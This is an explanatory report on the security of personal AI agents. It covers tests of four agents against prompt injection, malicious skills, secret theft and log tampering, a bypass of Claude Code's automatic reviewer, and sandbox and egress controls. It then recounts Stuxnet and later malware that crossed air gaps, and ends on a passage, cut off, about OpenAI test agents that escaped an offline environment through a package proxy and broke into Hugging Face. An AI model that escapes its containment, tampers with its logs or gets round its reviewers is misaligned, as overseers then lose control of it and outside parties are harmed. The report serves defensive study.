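### The four agents and the test

| Agent | Design | Main protections in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | Many features, running directly on the owner's computer | Few by default, and no sandbox |
| IronClaw | A security-focused rewrite with fewer features | Runs many tools in small sandboxes that can open only the agent's workspace and listed web addresses |
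| Nanobot | A deliberately small program whose core loop has under 6,000 lines | A Linux sandbox, off by default but switched on for the test |
| NemoClaw | NVIDIA's wrapper around an ordinary OpenClaw, released in March 2026 | Runs the whole agent in a container, filters its network traffic and keeps credentials outside |

The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine and restored a clean copy before every attack. They checked the operating system for effects, such as a changed file or a network connection, instead of relying on the agent's reply. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three tries. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was someone the agent already accepted messages from, and the other five used a malicious skill. All the agents ran on the open model Qwen 3.5.

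The table shows how many attacks succeeded, out of those that applied to each agent.

| Attack group | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running injected or downloaded commands | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills or memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Reaching the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
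| Messaging strangers or opening any web page | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Tampering with logs or avoiding audits | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 |

In the third row, the main test of the sandboxes, the three sandboxed agents let through only 2 of 15 attacks. Small mistakes caused both failures, which let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions.

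NemoClaw is better than its total suggests for an owner who doesn't share the agent. Its container holds one ordinary OpenClaw, so users, skills and memory are still mixed together inside. But it was the only agent that refused to open an arbitrary web page. IronClaw also had a list of allowed addresses, but the list probably didn't cover every way the agent could reach the web.

IronClaw avoided four attacks because it lacked the features they needed. Nanobot blocked eight attacks and IronClaw blocked five, but Nanobot would probably have done much worse with its sandbox off, which is the default.

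Two attacks worked on all four agents. One obtained another user's secret, which matters only if the agent has more than one user. The other made the agent message a stranger, which is a problem for any owner.

### How much the model matters

Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw, but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. The OpenClaw figure is probably too low, because the researchers didn't reword the attacks that GPT-5.5 refused. Still, changing the model made a large difference to OpenClaw, which has no sandbox. The five attacks that IronClaw blocked failed with all four models tested, because the limits that stopped them don't depend on the model's judgment.

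In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks with five models. On average, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw, another hardened agent. The rate was between 20% and 22% on all three agents with Claude Opus 4.6, but with GPT-5.4 it fell from 70% on OpenClaw to 22% on SeClaw.

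The small difference between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is weak evidence about NemoClaw's network controls. The researchers tested an early version in a replica, placed the credentials where the agent could read them, and simulated Google services that the agent was supposed to use. They credit NemoClaw only with running parts of the agent under different user accounts.

SeClaw gained much of its advantage by leaving features out. Malicious plugins, which run inside the runtime itself, succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model, but never on SeClaw, because it doesn't load plugins that come with skills. Hardening could also make an agent more vulnerable. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks hidden in documents succeeded 58% of the time on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw. Niu and colleagues think this is because SeClaw's tools have required fields, which the model filled with real credentials.

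### How the main protections work

In OpenShell, the sandbox software that NemoClaw uses, the owner lists the folders the agent may read and those it may also change. According to NVIDIA, the Linux kernel blocks access to everything else, and the lists stay fixed until someone rebuilds the sandbox. An owner who wants the agent to find last year's tax return and attach it to an email therefore has to copy the file into the sandbox first. The folder limits depend on a Linux feature called Landlock. On kernels without it, NVIDIA says, NemoClaw silently skips the limits and relies on ordinary file permissions.

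A system-call filter works at a lower level. The kernel checks each system call against a set of rules and refuses dangerous ones, including calls that could help a program get around the folder limits. The filter can also block repair work, such as mounting a disk or attaching a debugger to another program. It doesn't protect private files by itself, because a program uses the same system call to read a recipe as to read a password.

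A separate virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder, and the owner can delete the machine after a task and start a fresh one. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) mentions E2B, a service whose small virtual machines start in about 150 milliseconds. However, a separate machine makes it harder for the agent to do jobs on the owner's real desktop, such as tidying folders or using an installed app.

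NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes how a web search key can be kept outside the agent. The agent's settings contain a placeholder instead of the real key. When the agent sends a request with the placeholder, a gateway outside the sandbox checks the destination. If the rules allow the request, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. The agent never receives the key, but it can still use it for anything the rules allow. This setup makes it harder to connect services designed to store their own logins. NVIDIA says that WhatsApp's session credentials, for example, are still inside the sandbox.

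NemoClaw controls egress with a list of approved outside addresses. It blocks any address not on the list and asks the owner about it. It can also limit an address to particular programs, or allow reading but not posting. Approving each new address makes open-ended web research tedious. Approvals also accumulate, because each one lasts until the owner rebuilds the sandbox.

An address list can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data to a public site only to get a link it could cite. But the rules have to cover indirect ways of sending data. Willison describes an attack on Claude's web tool, which could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already opened. An attacker's page got the agent to spell out a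 user's name, home city and employer through its choice of which links to follow. The designers had assumed that following links from opened pages would reveal nothing private, and Anthropic has since stopped the tool from doing so.

### A virtual machine with an email token inside

Suppose an owner installs an agent in a virtual machine, shares no folders with it and gives it a token that can read, send and delete the owner's mail. A malicious email arrives, and the agent follows the instructions in it.

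| What the attacker wants | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| The tax folder on the owner's computer | The attack fails, because the virtual machine doesn't contain the folder |
| A malicious program on the owner's computer | The program runs only in the virtual machine, and the owner can delete it |
| Medical letters in the mailbox | The agent can find and forward them |
| Another account that resets passwords by email | The agent can open the reset link |
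| Deleted or forged mail | The agent can delete messages and write to the owner's contacts as the owner |

The virtual machine has worked as designed, but the mailbox is on the mail company's servers, and the token opens it from anywhere. If the attacker has copied the token, deleting the virtual machine doesn't help. The owner has to cancel the token with the mail company.

Moving the token to an outside gateway prevents the attacker from copying it, but the gateway still adds it to the agent's requests. A list of approved addresses doesn't help much either. The list has to include the mail service, because the agent needs to reach it, and the attacker's address appears only inside the message.

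Niu and colleagues explain that the mail service can't spot the problem either, because the agent uses the same credentials whether a request began with the owner, a skill or a malicious document. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized.

A narrower token would help more. Goel describes tokens that give an agent no more access than its user has, but that access is still too broad here, because the owner can read, send and delete everything in the mailbox. A read-only token would prevent the agent from forwarding, forging or deleting mail, though it could still read reset links and medical letters. The owner would therefore also need to limit where else the agent can send text.

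### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for deciding which capabilities to combine. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the designers need another reliable way to check them.

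Meta's example is an email assistant, which normally has all three. Its designers could remove one by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session, for example by researching on the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

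Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers destructive actions. He objected, however, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe", although this combination can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters, so an agent without access to those systems could change only unimportant things. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply resolves the contradiction, but it requires the designer to identify every system that matters in advance.

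mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks whether changing state includes the agent's own internal state. For an agent with a memory, it should. Otherwise, one session could read a malicious web page and save a false note, and a later session could act on the note with access to the owner's mail. Each session would satisfy the rule, but the attack would still work.

Supervision is the weakest part of the rule. In an Anthropic study described by Willison, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command shown to them during a coding session. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer for Claude Code would have blocked 89% of those actions. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past this reviewer 80% of the time and advised people to run unattended agents in a sandbox.

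Some evidence suggests the rule is stricter than many owners need. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent and try to extract a secret from it, and about 6,000 attempts failed. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 with written rules against obeying emails. Willison was impressed but still wouldn't rely on the model where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

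Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database without any untrusted input, so an agent that follows the rule could do the same.

### A separate computer and separate accounts

NVIDIA tells people trying its agent software to use a fresh device or virtual machine with no personal data or sensitive credentials. This advice combines isolating the agent with keeping sensitive data from it, two measures that owners often treat as one.

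| Setup | Owner's files | Owner's mailbox | What becomes harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday computer, owner's accounts | Exposed | Exposed | Very little |
| Separate computer, owner's accounts | Protected | Exposed | Working with files on the everyday computer |
| Everyday computer, agent's own accounts | Exposed | Usually still exposed through the logged-in browser | Acting in the owner's name |
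| Separate computer, agent's own accounts | Protected, except for copies the owner shares | Protected, except for messages the owner forwards | Both of the above |

Yue's setup resembled the one in the second row, with the agent running on a Mac mini and connected to her real mailbox. The third row shows that separate accounts give little protection while the agent can still use the owner's browser sessions. A virtual machine gives nearly the same protection as a second computer and costs less.

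The agent could still move the dentist appointment using its own email address. The owner would forward the clinic's confirmation, and the agent would write to the clinic. The clinic might refuse to discuss a patient with an unknown sender, and then the owner would have to send the message. The agent also couldn't check the owner's inbox for new mail, which is much of the reason people want an agent.

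### What a private user can get today

Confinement can now protect a private user's computer fairly well, including files the owner hasn't shared with the agent. NVIDIA's current documentation shows that the level of protection depends on choices made during setup. NemoClaw's default network setting, Balanced, gives the agent permission to download software packages, which may be malicious. The Restricted setting doesn't add this permission.

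Despite its name, the Personal setting removes most of the network protection that a private user would want. It lets every program in the sandbox reach almost any address through the ports that websites use, without approval. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted work with trusted data, which rules out an ordinary mailbox. To change the setting later, the owner has to create a new sandbox.

Since the tests, NemoClaw's managed setup has changed so that the agent shares a user account with the programs that supervise it inside the sandbox, and it can therefore interfere with them. The separation Niu and colleagues credited is available only in a different setup. The agent can also edit its own OpenClaw configuration, so NVIDIA tells owners to rely on the controls outside the sandbox.

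An owner who wants help with mail and documents could take these precautions:

- Run the agent in a virtual machine or on a spare computer, and copy in only the files it needs.
- Give it its own accounts where possible, and otherwise read-only tokens.
- In NemoClaw, choose Restricted, and check that the Linux kernel supports Landlock.
- Approve outside addresses one at a time, and rebuild the sandbox occasionally to clear old approvals.
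- Keep a backup that the agent can't reach.
- After a suspected attack, rebuild the sandbox and cancel every token the agent could use.

Recording the agent's activity from outside also helps. An attacker could erase session logs in three of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested. Even an intact log may show only that the agent ran a script, not which files the script opened. Bühler and colleagues therefore run the agent in a small virtual machine and record its system calls and network traffic. Their rules detected four of five kinds of malicious skill and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Their system is still a research tool, and it can only report a theft, which may already be over when the owner reads the alert.

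## Stuxnet and later attacks on disconnected networks

Stuxnet is the most famous malware designed to cross an air gap, meaning to reach computers with no connection to outside networks. Its makers wanted to damage the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant had to admit engineers with laptops and USB drives, and Stuxnet was designed to travel on those devices. Antivirus researchers discovered it in June 2010, about three years after the first known version appeared. Attackers have built at least 16 other toolkits for crossing air gaps, all of which also used USB drives.

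### The plant and its controllers

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas inside a fast rotor. The standard model at Natanz, the IR-1, turned 63,000 times a minute and broke often. Pipes linked the centrifuges into groups called cascades, each with 164 machines in 15 stages. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-system specialist Langner (2013) explains that Iran put up with constant breakdowns because it could build centrifuges faster than they crashed. A protection system cut off each failing centrifuge so that the rest of the cascade could keep running.

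Siemens controllers ran both the protection system and the motors. An industrial controller is a small computer with no screen or keyboard that operates valves, motors and other equipment in real time.

| System at Natanz | Controller | What it controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade Protection System | Siemens S7-417, one for up to six cascades (984 centrifuges) | Valves that isolated failing centrifuges, and the release of excess gas pressure |
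| Centrifuge Drive System | Siemens S7-315, one for each cascade (164 centrifuges) | The speed of the rotors |

Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, that run Siemens' Step 7 software. The security company Symantec notes in its February 2011 dossier on Stuxnet that such computers often have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network.

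This separation kept outsiders from reaching the controllers over a network. But the controllers ran whatever program an engineer's computer loaded onto them, and someone had to bring that computer, or files for it, to the equipment. The plant therefore depended on those computers and files being free of malware.

### The route in

The first known version of Stuxnet could not spread by itself. Someone had to install it on an engineer's computer or get the engineer to open an infected Step 7 file. In 2007, an unidentified person submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs. The sample looked almost exactly like an ordinary Siemens project, and no antivirus company recognized it as malware until about six years later.

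By June 2009 the attackers were using a version that copied itself. Langner infers that they could no longer infect authorized engineers directly, or that other people, whom they could not reach, had installed the motor controls. Symantec inferred a likely route for this version from its features, but calls the result speculation.

| Step | What made it possible |
| --- | --- |
| The attackers infected computers at five organizations with a presence in Iran | A contractor or insider, willing or not, probably brought the malware in, perhaps on a USB drive |
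| Stuxnet copied itself to other computers on the local network | Windows flaws, shared folders and shared Step 7 projects |
| It reached a programming computer that was never on an untrusted network | Someone plugged in an infected USB drive or opened an infected project |
| It changed the program on a controller | The controller accepted code from the programming computer |
| It hid the change | Engineers inspected the controller with the same Step 7 software, which Stuxnet had altered |

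The third step was to cross the air gap. From March 2010, Stuxnet used a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let it run from a USB drive without anyone starting a program. The designers of Windows had assumed that viewing a list of files could not run one of them. Stuxnet could also spread through infected Step 7 projects, which could reach the computer without a USB drive and which engineers opened as part of their normal work.

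Symantec counted four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not fixed when Stuxnet used them. Such flaws are usually called zero-days, meaning that the maker does not know about them and has no fix when an attacker uses them. But at least one was already public, because a security magazine had published details of the flaw in Windows' printing service in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft fixed it. Other malware had used another of the four, a flaw in how Windows handles shortcuts, in November 2008. The attackers also signed parts of Stuxnet with certificates stolen from two hardware companies so that Windows would accept those parts as legitimate drivers.

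According to Langner, Stuxnet took over the controllers through legitimate features of Siemens' products rather than bugs, and a manufacturer can't remove such features as quickly as it can fix a bug.

### Why it carried everything with it

Most spying malware starts small and downloads more code once it has found something interesting. Stuxnet could not rely on this, because the computer that mattered most probably could not contact the attackers. Its makers therefore included all the sabotage code before releasing it.

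The attackers also had to know the plant in detail beforehand. Symantec thinks they obtained design documents, perhaps through an insider or earlier malware, and built a copy of the control equipment for testing. Langner concludes that they must also have tested Stuxnet on a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed.

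The attackers could still send updates, though slowly. An infected computer with internet access could download a new version from their servers. Infected computers on the same local network then passed it to one another, so only one of them had to be online. Stuxnet could also update itself from an infected Step 7 project, so new code could reach a computer with no network connection.

But once the sabotage code was on a controller, the attackers could not switch it off, as Langner found nothing in Stuxnet that would disable it there. In August 2010 Iran blocked connections to the attackers' servers, which ended their remaining control, but the copies already inside could keep running. The air gap had made the attack impossible to call off, as well as harder to build and steer.

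### What the infection records show

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through, with the time of each infection. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and followed the lists back to 10 initial infections at five organizations, which it called Domains A to E.

| Period | Organizations infected directly |
| --- | --- |
| June and July 2009 | A, B, C and D, once each |
| March 2010 | B |
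| April and May 2010 | A and B once each, and three computers at E |

At Domain E, someone put the same infected USB drive into all three computers. The first infection at Domain A came 12 hours after the attackers finished that version, which suggests they had a quick way into the organization. That timing is uncertain because it depends on the computers' clocks. The median delay across all 10 infections was 26 days.

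About 12,000 infections descended from these 10. The single March 2010 infection at Domain B seems to have produced most of them, since that month's version accounts for 69% of the total. Symantec suggests the malware may have started in a less secure department, but warns the recovered samples may not be representative. Stuxnet limited its own spread by deleting itself from a USB drive after that drive had infected three computers.

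The often-quoted total of 100,000 infected computers comes from a different count. On July 20, 2010, Symantec began monitoring traffic to the attackers' servers. By September 29 it had seen about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran.

Both figures are probably too low because the count left out infected computers that couldn't reach the servers, including the disconnected machines the attackers most wanted. It also missed new infections in Iran from late August, when the country appears to have blocked traffic to the servers.

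### The two sabotage routines

Stuxnet had two routines for damaging centrifuges. The older routine, in the 2007 version, raised the gas pressure. The later one, which the attackers used from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors.

The overpressure routine took over the protection system's controllers and waited for a rare combination of conditions in the plant. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and fed them in a loop to the controller's own program, the automatic alarms and the control room screens. Meanwhile, Stuxnet closed valves near both ends of the cascade, so gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out. The valves that should have released the extra pressure stayed shut, probably because Stuxnet had also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, though Langner is less certain of this.

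The speed routine was much simpler and ran about once a month. In one run it raised the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 turns a minute, about a third above normal, for 15 minutes. In the next it took 50 minutes to slow them to 120 turns a minute and bring them back up. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass can break it.

Langner concludes that the attackers meant to wear the centrifuges out gradually. The overpressure routine monitored the centrifuges' condition and stopped before the gas could solidify. Solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of them at once and probably led Iranian engineers to the cause. The speed routine left the protection system running, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. If the centrifuges failed only a little more often, the engineers might blame the machines' old design or themselves.

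### What the operators saw

Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only in its overpressure routine. Many accounts say it did so while changing the rotor speeds, but Langner, who helped uncover the replay in 2010, calls this the most common technical misconception about the malware. Replaying readings would not have worked on the smaller controllers that ran the motors.

During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, which updated the speed readings in the controller's memory. Any monitoring screen would have taken its numbers from that memory, so it would have kept showing the last speeds from before the attack. A frozen number would have looked normal because operators expected rotor speed to stay constant. It is unclear whether Natanz displayed rotor speeds at all.

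| | Overpressure routine | Speed routine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the screens showed | 21 seconds of genuine readings, repeated | The last readings before the attack, unchanged |
| The controller's normal program | Kept running on false readings | Stopped for up to 50 minutes |
| How staff might have noticed | A change in the plant's layout could have made Stuxnet crash | Diagnostic tools, or the sound of the centrifuges slowing down |

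The speed routine was easier to discover than the replay story implies. An experienced engineer using the diagnostic tools would eventually have noticed that the controller's program had stopped, but would have needed a reason to suspect the motors. Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could also have heard 164 machines slow almost to a stop if they had taken off their ear protection.

### How it spread abroad

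According to another popular story, Stuxnet escaped from Natanz because of a programming error. An engineer's laptop was supposedly infected when it was connected to an infected controller, and it spread the malware when the engineer later went online.

Langner shows that a laptop could not have caught Stuxnet from an infected controller, because the controller held only the sabotage code, without the part that infects Windows computers. Stuxnet spread only between computers that shared a local network or exchanged files on USB drives. It did not search the internet for random victims, as many worms do.

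But contractors at Natanz also worked for other customers, and a laptop infected on one job could infect the network at the next. Other contractors who visited that second customer could then carry the malware further. Some companies also linked distant offices through virtual private networks, encrypted connections that make separate sites work like one local network, so Stuxnet could travel between continents over connections its victims trusted. Symantec similarly attributes the spread beyond the first five organizations to their work with partners.

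This rules out the story about the laptop, but it doesn't show how far the attackers wanted Stuxnet to spread. Langner thinks they expected and accepted the wider spread, because infected computers reported their names and addresses to the attackers' servers. Those reports could have revealed the contractors' other customers, perhaps including secret nuclear sites. Symantec treats the foreign infections as collateral damage that the attackers may have considered necessary. The more aggressive version released in March 2010 made discovery much more likely, and researchers found Stuxnet three months later.

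### What is still disputed

Nobody has publicly established who first carried Stuxnet into Natanz. Symantec leaves open whether it was a contractor or an insider, and whether that person knew they were carrying it. Langner believes contractors brought in the later version unknowingly. The early version might have needed more deliberate help, since it could spread only if someone installed it or opened an infected file. Infection records cannot show who carried it in, because they identify computers rather than people and the recovered samples go back only to June 2009.

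The physical damage is also uncertain. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* gives the common account that the attack destroyed numerous centrifuges. Langner is more cautious because no one outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and because the problems that international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause, since IR-1 centrifuges were breaking down long before Stuxnet.

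Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian program back by two years. This is hard to check, and it seems to conflict with his statement that the malware neither destroyed a substantial number of centrifuges nor greatly reduced production. He thinks destroying every running centrifuge would not have caused a longer delay. In the summer of 2010, Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges in operation and another 5,000 in storage.

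Most commentators believe that the United States and Israel were responsible for Stuxnet. The best-known evidence is a June 2012 New York Times report by David Sanger, based on conversations with high-ranking officials about a secret operation allegedly called Olympic Games. Langner finds it telling that officials were so eager to take credit. He also argues that the attackers needed the knowledge of people who had sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment before, and names the US Department of Energy and the CIA as potential suspects. The code supports the view that a state was involved, because few others could have tested it on a working cascade, but it does not show which state.

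### Seventeen toolkits and the USB drive

Stuxnet's purpose was much more unusual than its route into disconnected networks. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware toolkits built to attack air-gapped networks over about 15 years. All 17 ran on Windows, used USB drives to carry data across the gap and spied in some way. Stuxnet itself collected information about Siemens projects, according to SecurityWeek's report on the study.

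Attacks on disconnected networks began before Stuxnet. SecurityWeek mentions a 2005 sample of USBStealer, a tool of the espionage group Sednit. Researchers did not describe it publicly until 2014, so it may have been in use for years while people regarded Stuxnet as the first such attack.

ESET classifies most of the toolkits as connected. The attackers first infect a computer with internet access, often through a malicious email. When someone inserts a USB drive into that computer, the malware adds hidden code to the drive. When the same person uses the drive on the isolated network, the code collects files, and the drive later carries them back to the connected computer. The attackers don't have to go near the building. The rarer offline toolkits involve no internet-connected computer, so they need someone on site to prepare the drive and bring back the results.

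The toolkits started their code on the isolated computer in one of three ways.

| How the code started | What the attackers relied on |
| --- | --- |
| Automatically | A flaw in Windows, such as the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used |
| By deception | A user who opened a disguised document or installer |
| Deliberately | An accomplice with physical access |

More than three-quarters of the toolkits used malicious shortcuts or the Windows feature that automatically starts programs from a drive. Microsoft had fixed more than 10 critical flaws involving shortcuts over the previous decade, but those fixes protect an isolated computer only if somebody carries them to it and installs them.

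About half the toolkits could only send data out, so their makers had to decide which files to steal before the malware crossed the air gap. Most of the others could receive commands, but only a few simple ones. An air gap therefore limits spying considerably, even after the first infection. It limits sabotage less, because code that is complete on arrival can do damage without sending anything back.

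The study covers only attacks that someone discovered. Security companies find much of their malware through reports from customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send such reports. ESET knew three of the 17 toolkits only from leaked documents and had no samples to examine. The study's definition requires a hidden channel between the isolated system and the attacker, so it would leave out malware that someone installed once, by hand, to break a machine. Every toolkit used USB drives, which is still striking because the definition didn't require it.

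### GoldenJackal

Three years later, ESET described an espionage group called GoldenJackal, which had attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a government organization in the European Union from May 2022 to March 2024. The embassy attack gives an unusually clear picture of how a USB drive can connect two networks that never touch:

1. A USB drive picks up malware from an infected computer that has internet access.
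2. Someone plugs the drive into the isolated computer and opens what looks like a folder. This installs the malware, which writes a description of the computer to the drive.
3. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware there sends the description to the attackers, who reply with programs to run.
4. On the next visit to the isolated computer, the programs run without anyone clicking on anything.
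5. Stolen files leave on the drive, and the connected computer sends them to the attackers.

After one person mistakenly opened the false folder, the attack required only that the embassy's staff keep moving the same drive between computers as usual.

ESET never saw the program that first infected the isolated computer, but inferred it from a similar tool that the group used later. It also inferred, from what the other parts needed to work, that a program had copied files from that computer to the drive. It could not establish how the attackers had infected the connected computer. Such gaps are typical of these cases because the evidence comes mostly from the side of the network that investigators can see.

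ESET says that GoldenJackal built two separate toolsets in five years for reaching isolated systems, which would make it exceptionally capable. The evidence is stronger for the first toolset. In the later attacks, the component that spread malware by USB drive could have crossed an air gap, but its makers had not designed it specifically for that. Other components sent stolen files out through Google Drive and Outlook. A phrase in the group's code might mean that its developers speak Russian, but ESET gives this little weight and does not attribute the attacks to any country.

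### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Attackers still use this method. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler found a campaign that it attributes to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes two tools used in the campaign. One hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so that a person who tries to open a familiar document infects the computer. The other uses the drive to carry commands into the disconnected network and stolen data out of it.

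This design gives the attackers more control than many of the older toolkits did, since they can keep sending new commands to a particular isolated computer. But Park names no air-gapped network that the group entered. One file that the spreading tool needs was empty when the malware first installed it, and the attackers apparently had to fill it later. The campaign is good evidence of APT37's aims but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

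IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes SnakeDisk, a USB worm from 2025 that runs only on computers in Thailand. IBM suggests the attackers may have wanted to reach air-gapped government systems, because governments often use them. This is plausible, but a worm that spreads by USB drive is also useful against ordinary offices.

Some isolated networks can be attacked without crossing an air gap because they are still indirectly connected to the internet. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) reports that a group known as Velvet Ant stayed inside some networks for up to 10 years, including critical infrastructure with no direct internet connection. The attackers entered through internet-facing systems and moved inward from there, so they didn't need anyone to carry in a drive.

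### Signals through sound, light and heat

Researchers have shown much stranger ways to get data out of an isolated computer. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a profile of Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, whose team made computers leak data through fan noise, temperature changes and a blinking disk light that a drone filmed through a window. The team also got data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

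These experiments prove that the channels exist, but they don't show how an attacker would get malware onto the isolated computer, which has to happen before the fan or light can send anything. An attacker who does this with a USB drive can usually bring the data back on one too, which is simpler and doesn't require a receiver nearby.

ESET found no confirmed use of such a channel in any of the 17 toolkits. It mentions alleged sightings elsewhere, but none that had been publicly analyzed and reviewed by other experts. The later campaigns by GoldenJackal and APT37 also used USB drives. A hidden signal would be harder to discover than strange files on a drive, so the absence of known cases doesn't prove that nobody has used one, but it is still a good reason to deal with USB drives first.

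Outside the laboratory, people have recovered messages from signals that equipment gives off by accident. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* recounts how a Bell Labs researcher noticed in 1943 that a US military cipher machine produced a small burst of radio energy for each letter. Bell's engineers then listened to a working army cipher center from about 80 feet away and recovered roughly three-quarters of its messages within hours. They were testing their own side's security, but they needed no malware and no access to the machine. US intelligence agencies still build their most secret rooms to prevent this kind of leak, which they call TEMPEST. Few other organizations face an opponent willing to intercept radio signals from nearby.

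### How much protection an air gap gives

Langner harshly criticizes experts who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps, because Stuxnet was built to get past that defense. Contractors had permission to enter the plant and connect their computers to its most important equipment. Blocking network traffic does not stop someone from connecting a laptop directly to a control cabinet. Even a plant with excellent security may depend on small engineering firms with weaker security.

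ESET takes a milder position. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says an air gap adds protection but "is not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and careless habits. In its later study of GoldenJackal, ESET adds that breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and that only advanced espionage groups have built toolkits for it.

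The two views differ less than they seem to. Langner also considers separating networks good in itself, but objects to treating it as sufficient. The history supports both points. Air gaps have forced attackers to prepare everything in advance, wait for people to move drives, and work with little or no control over their malware. That probably keeps out most criminals, who can make money from easier targets, but it has not kept out states that could spend years trying to reach one particular place.

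An air gap can do harm if its owners believe it has solved the problem. The Hindustan Times reports that India's air force chief told a security conference that the country's defense networks were air-gapped, "so people cannot do cyber attack on that", and that the danger now came from insiders. The second point is partly right, but "insider" usually suggests a traitor, and most of the people who carried malware across air gaps probably did not know it. Vetting staff for loyalty would not find them. Langner thinks such unwitting insiders matter far more than the few who turn hostile.

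Restricting and monitoring USB drives is the most obvious improvement, and Dark Reading reports that ESET considers it the best defense. Dorais-Joncas told the publication that USB drives were the only observed way into air-gapped networks. This may be slightly too strong, because in Langner's account a contractor's infected laptop could bring Stuxnet in without a USB drive. A plant that banned USB drives but admitted visitors' laptops would still be exposed.

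Issuing special drives doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) describes a drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed for moving files safely between sensitive computers. Attackers put malicious code into the drive's access software. The code stole files from the protected part of the drive and spread to other drives of the same type, so staff were at risk even when they followed the rules.

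A plant like Natanz could have kept its own programming computers on site and made contractors use them. It would still have had to inspect every incoming project file, and antivirus software in 2007 did not recognize an infected one. Comparing the program on each controller with a trusted copy would have been a stronger check, but only if engineers read the controller from a clean computer, because Stuxnet hid its changes from anyone using an infected one. Langner notes that searching for one file name would have shown whether a programming computer was infected. But nobody defending the plant knew which file to look for until researchers analyzed Stuxnet in 2010.

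## How OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment with no direct internet connection and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. People had to carry the malware into Natanz, but OpenAI's agents got out without such help. Their environment included a shared service that fetched software packages from the internet, and the agents found ways to send other requests through it. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, but in September another of its models found a smaller gap.

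### The test environment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most its models could do.

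Each agent had its own container, with a command line, a browser and Python. The containers for these tests could not contact the internet directly. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI ran on its own servers. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory got it from the public registries. This is safer than letting every container contact the registries itself.

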